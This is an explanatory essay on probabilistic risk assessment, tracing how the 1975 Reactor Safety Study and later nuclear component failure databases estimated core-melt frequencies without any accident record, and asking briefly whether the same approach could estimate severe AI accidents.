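# Estimating unprecedented accidents from component failure data, from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to AI

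## The problem of an accident with no history

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will suffer a serious accident, and how much harm will follow, when few or no such accidents have happened. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, break each into smaller failures, and combine the probabilities of those failures to estimate how often the accident will occur. The first full-scale example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. Whether the same method can work for artificial intelligence is an open question.

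By 1975 about 50 large commercial reactors were running in the United States. The accident that mattered most was a core melt, in which the uranium fuel loses its cooling, heats itself past its melting point and releases radioactive material that the plant may fail to contain. The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases, but no American commercial reactor of the type in the study had ever melted its fuel.

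### How much a clean record proves

A count of zero still gives some information about how often accidents happen. If accidents strike at random with a constant average frequency f per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the chance of getting through T reactor-years without one is e^(−fT), which falls as f grows. By convention, statisticians set the 95% upper bound on f at the value that would have given a clean record only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−fT) = 0.05 gives fT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T.

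Medicine uses the same rule, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. If n patients have no adverse event and n is above 30, the upper bound on the event's probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication therefore cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%.

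For reactors the result is discouraging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without melted fuel, which gives a bound of 3/200, or 0.015 per reactor-year. That is one melt in about 67 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 reactors, which the country expected to have by about 1980, it would mean three melts every two years. Regulators thought the true figure far lower, but the record alone could not exclude this one. Lower bounds need much longer records:

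| Upper bound on the frequency, per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time needed with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 30,000 years |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lengthened the commercial record by adding military power reactors. This gave almost 2,000 reactor-years with no accident affecting the public, which the Commission took to suggest a frequency below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. That is slightly optimistic, since the 95% upper bound for no accidents in 2,000 reactor-years is about 3/2,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. The estimate also treats military reactors as evidence about commercial ones. And because a core can melt without affecting anyone outside the plant, the longer record is only weak evidence of how often cores melt.

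A clean record is also little help in distinguishing between small frequencies. If the true frequency were one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years would have been 82%. If it were one in a million, the chance would have been above 99.9%. The record is consistent with both frequencies, although one is a thousand times higher than the other.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations, and recommends instead a full probability distribution that draws on all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. This matters for any method that multiplies many small probabilities, so an analyst cannot use 3/n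 for a valve they have never seen fail, do the same for every other part, and expect a sensible total.

### Estimates before 1975

By 1975, engineers had wanted to know the probability of a reactor accident for 25 years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces the attempts to estimate it from 1950, when a safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor, was worried about the reactors at Hanford in Washington state. The committee said a demonstrated probability of one in a million would settle its concerns. General Electric, which ran the site, tried to calculate probabilities but lacked the operating experience and computing power.

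In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted an upper limit on the damage. The laboratory assumed the worst possible accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

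The AEC had no comparable basis for estimating the probability, because no commercial plant was yet operating and only a few very small military ones existed. It relied on a poll of experts, which put the accident in the range of one in a million per reactor-year, and it conceded, in words that Wellock quotes, that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the detailed description of the catastrophe for years.

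The AEC hoped that an update would repair the damage. Brookhaven began one in 1964, and the estimated consequences were worse because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the update estimated 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. To put these figures in context, the AEC sought a proper estimate of the probability of a major accident, and Wellock describes two that it received. One came from Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, which used the limited operating data to put the frequency at no more than one major accident per 500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that allowed up to two a year. The figure looks very much like an upper bound derived from a short record with no major accidents, and such a bound gives little indication of the true rate.

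The other answer, a probability between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per reactor-year, came from a mixture of judgment, failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems. Even at the top of that range, one reactor would be expected to have a single accident in 100 million years. At their closest, the two answers differed by a factor of 200,000. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency didn't publish the update until the threat of a lawsuit forced it to in 1973.

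Experts also disagreed about how often one safety system would fail. A reactor must be able to stop its chain reaction quickly when something disturbs it, and in 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that this emergency shutdown failed about once in a thousand attempts. General Electric put the odds of a disturbance without a shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler had allowed for a single fault, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, that disables every backup together, and a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000, which makes Epler's estimate look reasonable and General Electric's far too low. The debate led AEC staff to write down an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and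 one in ten million for any single sequence of events leading to one. As Wellock points out, nobody could verify such a goal from experience. By the rule of three, verifying the smaller number would take 30 million accident-free reactor-years.

By the early 1970s, the bounds that operating records put on the probability of an accident were too loose to be reassuring. Estimates calculated from component failure data tended to be implausibly low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that earlier reliability work often produced results "so small as to contradict common experience."

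### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Some of the confusion came from the word "risk" itself. The definition that nuclear analysts now commonly use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyze a risk, they argue, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

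R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In these terms WASH-740 supplied an s and an x, with a poll in place of p.

Many people define risk as probability times consequence, but Kaplan and Garrick prefer probability *and* consequence, because a single average hides rare disasters among common mishaps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a version of the product in 1975 and noted that an accident that kills one person every year has the same average toll as one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, yet society does not regard them as equal. Kaplan and Garrick instead keep the list of scenarios, or a curve drawn from it that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

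They also distinguish frequency from probability, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, so it can be measured, at least in principle. They use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which one can have about an event that has never occurred. A reactor PRA normally uses both. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) describes the usual result as a frequency with a probability distribution around it, which expresses how unsure the analysts are. For the reactor itself, the main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. In later stages, analysts trace the radioactive material out of the containment building and then estimate injuries, deaths and economic losses.

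### Building a frequency from parts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used coins to explain how p can be estimated without a record. Probably nobody has ever thrown fifty heads in a row with a fair coin, but the chance of doing so is 0.5^50, or about one in 10^15. This can be calculated without making 10^15 attempts only because the chance of heads on one throw is well known and no throw influences the next.

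Real systems have parts of different kinds, and analysts need a way to keep track of which failures matter together. Bell Labs devised one in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. The next year it illustrated the method with a household gas water heater, in a diagram that Wellock reproduces. The event to avoid is a burst tank. A burner heats the tank, and a device measures the water's temperature and signals a controller, which closes the gas valve when the water is hot enough. If the burner stays on anyway, pressure builds until a relief valve opens to release it.

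Bell's diagram is a fault tree. It starts from the system failure, F, and works backward to the part failures that would cause it, joining them with AND and OR. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to lift (A) AND the burner fails to shut off. The burner fails to shut off if the temperature device fails (B) OR the controller fails (C) OR the gas valve sticks open (D). In the algebra of logic, where multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, this is

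F = A(B + C + D)

Multiplying out gives AB, AC and AD. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of part failures that can make the system fail. A broken relief valve, a failed controller and a stuck gas valve would also burst the tank, but that combination is not minimal, because the relief valve and either of the others are enough. Even without probabilities, the list shows that no single failure can burst the tank, since every set contains two parts. The relief valve appears in all three sets, so a better relief valve makes all of them less likely, while a better controller does so for only one.

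An event tree analyzes the same accident in the other direction. It begins with an initiating event, the disturbance that starts a possible accident, and runs forward through the success or failure of each safety function. Here the initiating event is a burner that will not shut off. If the relief valve opens, hot water spills onto the floor, but if the valve sticks shut, the tank bursts. A reactor's event tree might begin with a broken pipe, then branch on whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. The analyst needs a probability at each fork and gets it from a fault tree for that system.

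Parts that run continuously have a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour or year of service, though engineers use the term for several different quantities. Standby parts have a probability of failure on demand, the chance that they fail when needed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the probability that a manual valve is closed because of a fault in the valve itself at about one in 10,000 per demand, and the probability that an operator fails to open it at one in 100 in some circumstances.

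Suppose, with invented figures, that the heater's temperature device and controller each fail once in 100 years and its gas valve fails three times in 100 years. The burner then runs away 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. If the relief valve fails on one demand in 100, the tank bursts 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years of use. Someone watching whole heaters would need some 6,000 heater-years to see about three burst tanks. The method is attractive because studying the parts takes far less observation. Someone could watch 100 heaters for a year and expect five runaway burners, then test 300 relief valves on a bench and expect three failures.

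The multiplication is valid only if the relief valve is no more likely to stick when the burner has run away than at any other time. Suppose mineral scale from hard water fouls both the temperature device and the relief valve, so the relief valve fails in one runaway out of ten. The tank then bursts ten times as often as the calculation predicted, although each part's overall record may look much the same. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited Rasmussen, had doubts about this assumption and others. Wellock quotes his view that no one could yet be sure probability analysis covered every way of failing, that its model matched the failures that would really occur, or that adequate failure data existed. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered in March 1972. The AEC went ahead with the study that summer.

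Severe AI accidents, such as a mass-casualty attack made possible by an AI system, also have no record from which to calculate a frequency. But analysts can test parts of an AI system many times, checking whether a filter blocks a harmful answer or a human reviewer catches a dangerous action. Can they estimate the likelihood of a severe accident from the failures of such parts, as reactor engineers did for a meltdown?

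## How the Reactor Safety Study calculated a meltdown frequency

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about 60 people, and cost about four million dollars. Rasmussen directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the team first planned to rely mainly on fault trees. Fault trees worked well for finding how one safety system could fail, but poorly for describing accidents in which several systems succeed or fail in turn and affect one another. The team therefore used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate most of the probabilities at the branch points. Wellock regards this combination as the study's key innovation.

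### Two plants and the ways to melt their fuel

The team could not analyze every American reactor, so it chose one plant of each main type. Surry Unit 1 was a pressurized water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the water around the core from boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2 was a boiling water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating.

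To list the initiating events, the analysts first located the radioactive material. By the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures, the core of a typical large reactor held about eight billion curies. The next largest store, the spent fuel pool, held on average less than 5% as much. About 98% of the radioactivity stays in the fuel as long as the fuel is properly cooled, so a large release requires melted fuel. Fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the plant removes it. It can still melt after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive fragments keep decaying and at first give off about 7% of the reactor's earlier heat output.

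By this reasoning, an accident could begin in two main ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a transient, something else, such as a loss of grid power, requires the reactor to shut down. The core melts if the shutdown fails or if the systems that should remove the remaining heat fail. The team sorted pipe breaks by size, from half-inch holes to a complete break in a pipe about three feet wide, partly because high-pressure pumps deal with small breaks and low-pressure pumps with large ones. It also considered ruptures of the reactor vessel, of the steam generators, and between the cooling system and the systems connected to it.

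The team needed a frequency for each initiating event. Each plant had about ten transients a year, including a few planned shutdowns, which was enough to count. The team had to derive the frequencies of pipe breaks from failure data. It did not put a number on sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it.

### Event trees and fault trees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrated the next step with a large pipe break, after which the plant needs four things: electric power, emergency core cooling, removal of radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, and a containment building that holds. Each can succeed or fail, which gives 2^4 = 16 paths. But the other systems cannot work without electricity, so the eight paths in which power fails are treated as one, leaving nine paths in total.

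The analyst calculates the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the break by the probability of each failure along the way. Successes hardly change the answer, because their probabilities are close to one. The same system can have different failure probabilities on different branches, since an earlier failure may make a later one more likely.

The event trees had no branches for partial success. Where the team could not calculate the effect of a partly working system, it treated the system as failed. It also treated any melting as a melt of the whole core. These simplifications raised the estimate. The team used a second set of event trees to trace the accident through the containment building to a release outside.

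The Commission also gave a simplified fault tree for a loss of electric power. The safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so losing either disables them. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing usable power is about 0.002. If the analyst has no direct record of such a loss, they break it down into its causes. Alternating current, for example, fails only if both the grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, and each of those failures has its own causes. The tree stops at events for which failure data exist. These include mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, which in many of the study's trees contributed more than broken hardware did.

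A plant has thousands of possible accident paths, and the team could not study all of them closely. It first analyzed many under pessimistic assumptions, then reanalyzed those that still looked important more realistically, sometimes several times. A few paths accounted for most of the frequency of each type of release.

### A worked example

A small example shows the arithmetic from start to finish. All its numbers are invented.

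Suppose a small pipe break occurs 10^-3 times a year, or once in 1,000 years of operation. The plant has two pump trains for emergency cooling, each with its own pump and equipment, and either train can cool the core alone. Both draw water through one shared valve. Each train fails on one demand in 100 (10^-2), and the valve fails on one demand in 10,000 (10^-4). The event tree has a single fork after the break, where either the cooling works or the core melts.

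Let A be the failure of the first train, B the failure of the second and V the failure of the valve. No water arrives by the first route if A or V occurs, and none arrives by the second if B or V occurs. Cooling fails when both routes fail:

F = (A + V)(B + V) = AB + AV + VB + VV

The last term is just V, because both routes contain the same valve. AV and VB are redundant, because V is enough without either pump failure. This leaves

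F = AB + V

The minimal cut sets are therefore the two pump trains together, and the valve alone. Their probabilities are:

- both pump trains: 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-4
- the shared valve: 10^-4

The sum is 2 × 10^-4. (Adding them counts the overlap twice, but the overlap is only 10^-8.) Multiplying by the frequency of the break gives

10^-3 × 2 × 10^-4 = 2 × 10^-7 per year

or one core melt from this cause in five million years.

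An analyst who skipped the reduction to minimal cut sets might give each route a failure probability of 0.0101, multiply the two, and get about 1.02 × 10^-4. That is roughly half the correct figure, because the analyst has treated one valve as two independent valves.

Engineers can also use the cut sets to see which improvements would help. The valve is 100 times as reliable as either pump train, yet it accounts for half the risk. A third pump train would cut the melt frequency by about half, but a fourth would reduce it very little further. A second valve beside the first would also cut the frequency by about half. Adding both a third train and a second valve would reduce it nearly 200-fold if all the failures were independent.

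### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knew the failure rates exactly, so the team gave each one a range. Most ranges spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. The team used a lognormal distribution for each rate, so the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The true rate is then as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. This distribution suits quantities known only to within some factor, and it never produces a negative rate.

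The team combined these distributions using the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is.

In the pump-and-valve example, suppose the invented figures are middle values, and the central 90% of each distribution spans a factor of 10 for the pump trains and the valve, and a factor of 100 for the pipe break. If the computer draws each input independently, about 90% of the results fall between 2 × 10^-8 and 3 × 10^-6 per year. Their average is about 8 × 10^-7, roughly four times the single-number answer, because a few very high results raise it. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the pipe break. Even if the pump and valve figures were known exactly, the range would still be 100 to one, so more pump tests would be a poor way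 to improve this estimate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that a risk assessment can tolerate errors too large for ordinary reliability work. An engineer choosing between two designs may need their failure rates to within a factor of three, but for a very rare accident, an error of a factor of ten or more may not change the conclusion. The Commission reported that the exact shape of the distributions made little difference, and that the calculated failure probabilities of whole systems closely matched experience wherever measured values existed. This agreement is good evidence for the fault trees of those systems, but it cannot confirm the frequency of a core melt, which also depends on the initiating events and on several systems failing in the same accident.

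The Commission estimated that the final accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. That range was probably too narrow. Bartel's history of the study, *WASH-1400* (2016), quotes a member of a later independent review who said the team had underestimated its uncertainties "by a good deal."

### One in 20,000

In the August 1974 draft, the frequencies of all the paths to a core melt added up to about one in 17,000 per reactor-year, according to Wellock. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave about one in 20,000 in the final report of October 1975. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a one in 200 chance of a melt each year, and they would have to run for 600 years without one to confirm the figure from experience.

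Multiplying by 100 assumes that Surry and Peach Bottom represent the other 98 plants. The team thought this would overstate the risk, if anything, because the two were the 24th and 34th large American plants to come into operation, with designs begun in 1966, and the AEC had since tightened its safety requirements. For the same reason, the team advised against extending the results beyond 100 reactors and about five years. But the team had examined only two plants, and even if designs were generally getting safer, a particular plant could still have an unusual weakness.

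The draft figure surprised the people who had commissioned the study. It was almost 60 times higher than the rough estimate of one in a million that Rasmussen had given the AEC in May 1973, before doing much work on the fault trees. That estimate had matched what AEC officials already believed.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, because the early estimate covered only core melts with serious health consequences, while the later figure covered all core melts. To estimate the harm, the team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data. It estimated that an accident killing ten or more people soon afterward would happen about once in three million reactor-years. On these figures, only about one core melt in 150 would be that deadly. Bartel writes that the study found accidents to be more frequent than people had expected, but most of them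 less harmful.

The study also showed that the sudden break of a large pipe mattered less than people had thought. This was the most prominent of the "design-basis" accidents that regulators had required designers to prepare for. According to Wellock, the major contributors to the risk were small pipe breaks, human error and shared causes that disable several parts at once.

Small breaks can add more to the melt frequency than large ones simply because they happen more often. If a large break in the worked example happened a tenth as often as the small one, and the cooling was equally reliable after both, the large break would add only a tenth as much. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error.

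### Six premises

A valid calculation still needs true inputs. In 1953, General Electric began an attempt at Hanford to combine the probabilities of small malfunctions, but it ran into trouble within eight months. Bartel reports that the staff could not imagine all the paths to failure and that their failure data did not fit the statistical method. No one involved understood both statistics and reactors. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short Nuclear Regulatory Commission retrospective on the 1975 study, likewise says that fault trees gave realistic odds of a meltdown only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to identify the important sequences.

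The full inference, from the failures of parts to the frequency of an accident nobody has seen, depends on six premises:

1. **The system divides into parts with recognizable failures.** If it does not, the fault tree has no clear events at the bottom, and two analysts watching the same equipment may count different numbers of failures.
2. **Each part has a relevant record.** If the 10^-2 for a pump train comes from pumps of another design or with easier work to do, the result describes some other plant.
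3. **The analysis accounts for dependence between failures.** If one cause can disable both pump trains, multiplying 10^-2 by 10^-2 makes their joint failure look much rarer than it is.
4. **The rates still hold in the conditions of the accident.** If a pump runs well in routine tests but seizes in hot steam, its test record understates how often it will fail after a pipe break.
5. **Analysts know the frequency of initiating events.** If pipes break ten times as often as the analysts believe, the core melts ten times as often too, however good the data on pumps and valves.
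6. **The list of scenarios is close to complete.** If the list omits a way to melt the core, the total is too low by the whole frequency of the missing scenario.

Rasmussen's team gave some support for each premise. For the fourth, reliability specialists judged how radiation and high-temperature steam would affect equipment, so the team raised the failure rates and widened their ranges. For the sixth, the team relied largely on physics. Nearly all the radioactive material was in the core, only melting could release much of it, and engineers had spent over 20 years studying how fuel might overheat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought it unlikely that the team had missed an accident large enough to change the overall risk significantly, but acknowledged that nobody could prove the list complete. In a later assessment that covered Surry and Peach Bottom again, the commission described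 failures that engineers had recognized less well in 1975, including leaks through failed seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water.

The Monte Carlo ranges cover only some of these possible errors. If the true failure rate of a valve is three times the middle estimate, a wide enough range will include it. But the computer draws values only for events that someone has put in the trees, and it combines them according to the trees' structure. The ranges therefore don't account for missing scenarios or unrecognized shared causes, either of which usually makes the estimate too low.

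## Component failure rates and the databases that hold them

The worked example assumed that each pump train fails on one demand in 100. In a real study, analysts have to estimate that number by dividing the number of failures by the number of demands. Most of the work is deciding what counts as part of the pump and which events count as failures, and working out how many demands there were.

### Boundary, failure mode, count and exposure

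Before estimating a component's failure rate, an analyst has to define its boundary, meaning which parts count as belonging to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study's component data in *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). That volume treats a pump and the motor that drives it as one component, because the available records did not let the team tell motor failures from pump failures. An analyst who uses its pump failure rate and also adds the motor to the fault tree as a separate part counts the motor failures twice. For diesel generators, the volume uses one boundary that covers the complete plant, including its starters, pumps and fuel system, and another that covers only the engine.

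A failure rate also has to be for a specific failure mode. A valve may fail to open, fail to close, plug, leak, or move without a command, and these failures can enter a fault tree at different places. Each mode also needs a threshold for what counts as failure. Many of the instrument failures that plants reported in 1972 were switches whose settings had drifted outside the limits in the plant's license, but some of those switches might still have worked in time. The NRC warned that its figures for drift might be pessimistic for instruments with wide tolerances.

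A failure enters the count only if somebody notices it. Plants had found valves whose gate had come off its stem and lodged shut while the position monitor still showed the valve open. The monitor tracked the position of the drive, not the gate.

Exposure is the amount of service in which the failures could have happened. It is measured in hours or demands, or for pipes, in length multiplied by hours. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which gives averages for American reactors using data through 2020, reports five small leaks in 15.8 billion foot-hours of piping outside the service water system.

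### Starting and running

A standby pump can fail to start, or it can start and then stop. Failure to start has a probability per demand, while failure during running has a rate per hour, so they need separate records. For standby pumps with electric motors, Ma and colleagues found 227 failures to start in 410,593 demands and estimated a mean probability of 5.9 × 10^-4, or about one in 1,700. Once such a pump is running, the failure rate is 9.1 × 10^-5 per hour during the first hour and 8.1 × 10^-6 per hour after that. If an accident requires the pump for 24 hours, its total chance of failing is about 8.7 × 10^-4, and failure to start accounts for two-thirds of that.

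Diesel generators, by contrast, are more likely to fail while running than when starting. They fail to start on 2.2 of every 1,000 demands, then fail at a rate of 3.3 per 1,000 during the first hour of carrying load and 1.2 per 1,000 for each hour afterward. Over 24 hours, the total probability of failure is about 3.2%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the hours after the first. A long record of successful starts is therefore weak evidence that a diesel will power a plant for a day without the grid.

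A pump that fails to start on demand may have failed earlier, while it stood idle. Suppose such hidden failures, from corrosion for example, occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and a test every T hours reveals them and leads to a repair. A real demand comes, on average, halfway between two tests, so the chance that the pump has already failed is about λT/2. Doubling the interval between tests doubles that chance, even for the same pump. If the strain of starting breaks the pump instead, the interval makes no difference and extra tests only add wear. Analysts cannot distinguish these two mechanisms from a count of failed starts alone.

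### The figures of 1975

Ideally, an engineer borrows a failure rate from a part with the same "pedigree": type, manufacturer, failure mode, specifications and environment. Rasmussen's team could rarely do that because reactor operators had kept their histories with little thought of statistics. The team also drew on data from the armed forces, NASA and general industry, and mostly classified parts by generic type alone. Failure rates can vary widely within a type such as "pump". In the recent American data, standby pumps driven by steam turbines fail to start nine times as often as those driven by electric motors.

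For each part, the team plotted the values from the sources, judged how much weight each deserved, and chose a range that covered about 90% of them. The sources generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, which set the width of most ranges. The ends of each range became the 5th and 95th percentiles of the part's lognormal distribution.

The NRC argued that because the study needed only order-of-magnitude results, the team could use data too uncertain for ordinary reliability work, and how well each source applied mattered less. That defense is fair for a single part but weaker for a cut set that contains two identical parts. If the failure rate for one pump is three times too low, so is the rate for the other, and the estimate of their joint failure is nine times too low.

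The team used actual nuclear experience, where it had any, as the main basis for setting and checking the ranges. Plants reported about 700 failures and anomalies in 1972. The team kept only plants that had operated for the whole year and only failures relevant to the safety-related parts in the study, which left 303 failures at 17 plants. Valves accounted for 34% of them, instruments for 16%, pumps for 8% and diesel generators for 7%. The hourly rate was

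λ = n / (P × C × T)

where n is the number of failures, P the number of plants, C the average number of such components in a plant, and T the hours per plant. The 17 plants had about 50 pumps each and 24 pump failures, so the rate was

24 / (17 × 50 × 8,760) = 3.2 × 10^-6 per hour

To get a probability per demand, the team replaced the hours with the number of tests a year, which it assumed was 12 for each pump. The same 24 failures then give 24 / (17 × 50 × 12), or 0.0024 per test. Because both calculations use all 24 failures, neither separates the pumps that failed to start from those that stopped.

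The diesel figures have a similar problem, because they count some failures that evidently happened after the generator had started. With three generators per plant and monthly tests, 21 failures in 612 tests give 0.034 per demand. The team's final range for a diesel failing to start was 0.01 to 0.1, with a median of 0.03. But the 21 failures include a generator whose output fluctuated and another that would not take additional load. The NRC's definition of demand probability allowed for this by including failure to keep operating for long enough. A later figure that counts only failures to start will be lower even if the machines are no more reliable.

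### Updating a rate with new failures

Dividing failures by hours gives a rate of zero for any part that has never failed, and it gives no range. Analysts now commonly describe what they know about a rate λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)

and whose mean is α/β. One can think of α as a number of failures and β as the hours in which they occurred. If failures strike at random at a constant rate, the probability of seeing n of them in T hours follows the Poisson formula:

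e^(−λT) (λT)^n / n!

Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' rule requires, gives a product proportional to λ^(α+n−1) e^(−(β+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution. Updating the estimate therefore means adding n to α and T to β.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 17 plants each have 10 components of some type, and that five of these components fail in a year. The exposure is 17 × 10 × 8,760 = 1,489,200 hours, and dividing the five failures by it gives a rate of 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour. An analyst with no earlier information can start from α = 0.5 and β = 0, a standard choice named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The update gives α = 5.5 and β = 1,489,200, so the mean is 3.7 × 10^-6 per hour, with a 90% range from 1.5 × 10^-6 to 6.6 × 10^-6.

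Suppose an older handbook suggests 10^-5 per hour, and the analyst gives it the weight of two failures in 200,000 hours. After the update, α = 7 and β = 1,689,200, and the mean is 4.1 × 10^-6. The handbook figure was three times the observed rate, but it changes the estimate only slightly because it counts for so few hours. It has more influence on the estimate for a single plant. If the plant's ten components have no failures in a year, they add only 87,600 hours to the handbook's 200,000, and the estimate falls from 10^-5 to about 7 × 10^-6.

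The 90% range in the first calculation spans only a factor of four, much narrower than the 1975 ranges, because the calculation assumes that all 170 components share one true failure rate. The NRC calculated comparable bounds for its 1972 data, usually a factor of 3 to 10 wide, but set them aside because they did not include the error from combining different failure modes and pedigrees.

For failures on demand, a beta distribution works the same way, with a count of successes in place of hours. It also gives a usable estimate for a part that has never failed. Ma and colleagues found no failures to open in 44,791 demands on check valves. With the Jeffreys prior, they get a mean of 1.1 × 10^-5, about a sixth of the 6.7 × 10^-5 upper bound from the rule of three. An analyst can add many such means without the overestimate that builds up when adding upper bounds.

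### Fifty years of reactor data

By 2007, American reactors had produced enough data to replace most of the borrowed figures. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) mainly used data from 1998 to 2002. This first edition, which Ma and colleagues later updated, covered about 50 component types and 150 combinations of type and failure mode, along with the frequencies of initiating events. The NRC reported that failure rates had generally fallen since the 1980s.

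Updates followed with data through 2010, 2015 and 2020. Plants report their failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Idaho National Laboratory, which analyzes the data for the NRC, then reviews the reports. Its staff often recode them, and correct or remove suspect counts of demands and hours. The latest averages mostly use data from 2006 to 2020. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains this choice as a compromise between reflecting recent performance, which had improved, and keeping enough data.

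Idaho National Laboratory has since extended some of the underlying studies. Its *Enhanced Component Performance Study* of emergency diesel generators has data through 2022, and its *System Study* of emergency power systems has data through 2024. According to the laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, the next full set of averages, with data through 2025, is planned for around 2026.

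The table compares four failure modes. Each entry is a median, with the 90% range in parentheses.

| Failure mode | NRC, 1975 | Ma and colleagues, 2006–2020 | Failures and exposure, 2006–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 0.03 (0.01–0.1) | 0.0022 (0.0015–0.0030) | 136 in 61,363 demands |
| Diesel generator fails while running, per hour | 0.003 (0.0003–0.03) | 0.0011 (0.0004–0.0023) | 155 in 137,584 hours |
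| Pump fails to start, per demand (recent figure: standby, electric motor) | 0.001 (0.0003–0.003) | 0.0005 (0.0001–0.0014) | 227 in 410,593 demands |
| Circuit breaker fails to open or close, per demand | 0.001 (0.0003–0.003) | 0.0010 (0.00004–0.0052) | 102 in 119,027 demands |

The diesels' rate of failure to start seems to have fallen by a factor of 14, but part of the drop comes from the change of definition. Adding failures in the first hour under load raises the recent figure to about 0.0055, roughly a sixth of the 0.034 that the NRC counted in 1972. The median for circuit breakers has hardly changed, and their range is wider than in 1975 despite more than 100,000 recorded demands. Where Ma and colleagues find that plants differ, their distribution describes the spread between plants, and this reflects real differences that more data will not shrink.

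### Offshore platforms and electronics

Other industries organize their databases differently. Oil and gas companies began pooling their records in the early 1980s in a project called OREDA, originally short for Offshore Reliability Data. Its handbook covers machinery such as compressors, gas turbines and pumps, as well as valves, fire and gas detectors, and subsea equipment. OREDA draws a boundary around each class of equipment and divides the equipment inside it into subunits, and then into "maintainable items", the smallest things a crew would normally repair or replace.

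OREDA also grades failures by severity. A critical failure stops the equipment from doing its job immediately, a degraded failure leaves it working below specification, and an incipient failure will get worse if nobody deals with it. These grades are a practical answer to the problem of the drifting switches, because an analyst can put only the critical failures into a fault tree and leave the others to maintenance planners. This requires crews on different platforms to grade failures in the same way.

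Electronics engineers have often calculated failure rates instead of looking them up. The US military's handbook MIL-HDBK-217, last revised in 1995, gives a base rate for each type of electronic part and multiplies it by factors for such things as temperature, quality and environment:

λ(part) = λ(base) × π(temperature) × π(quality) × π(environment) × …

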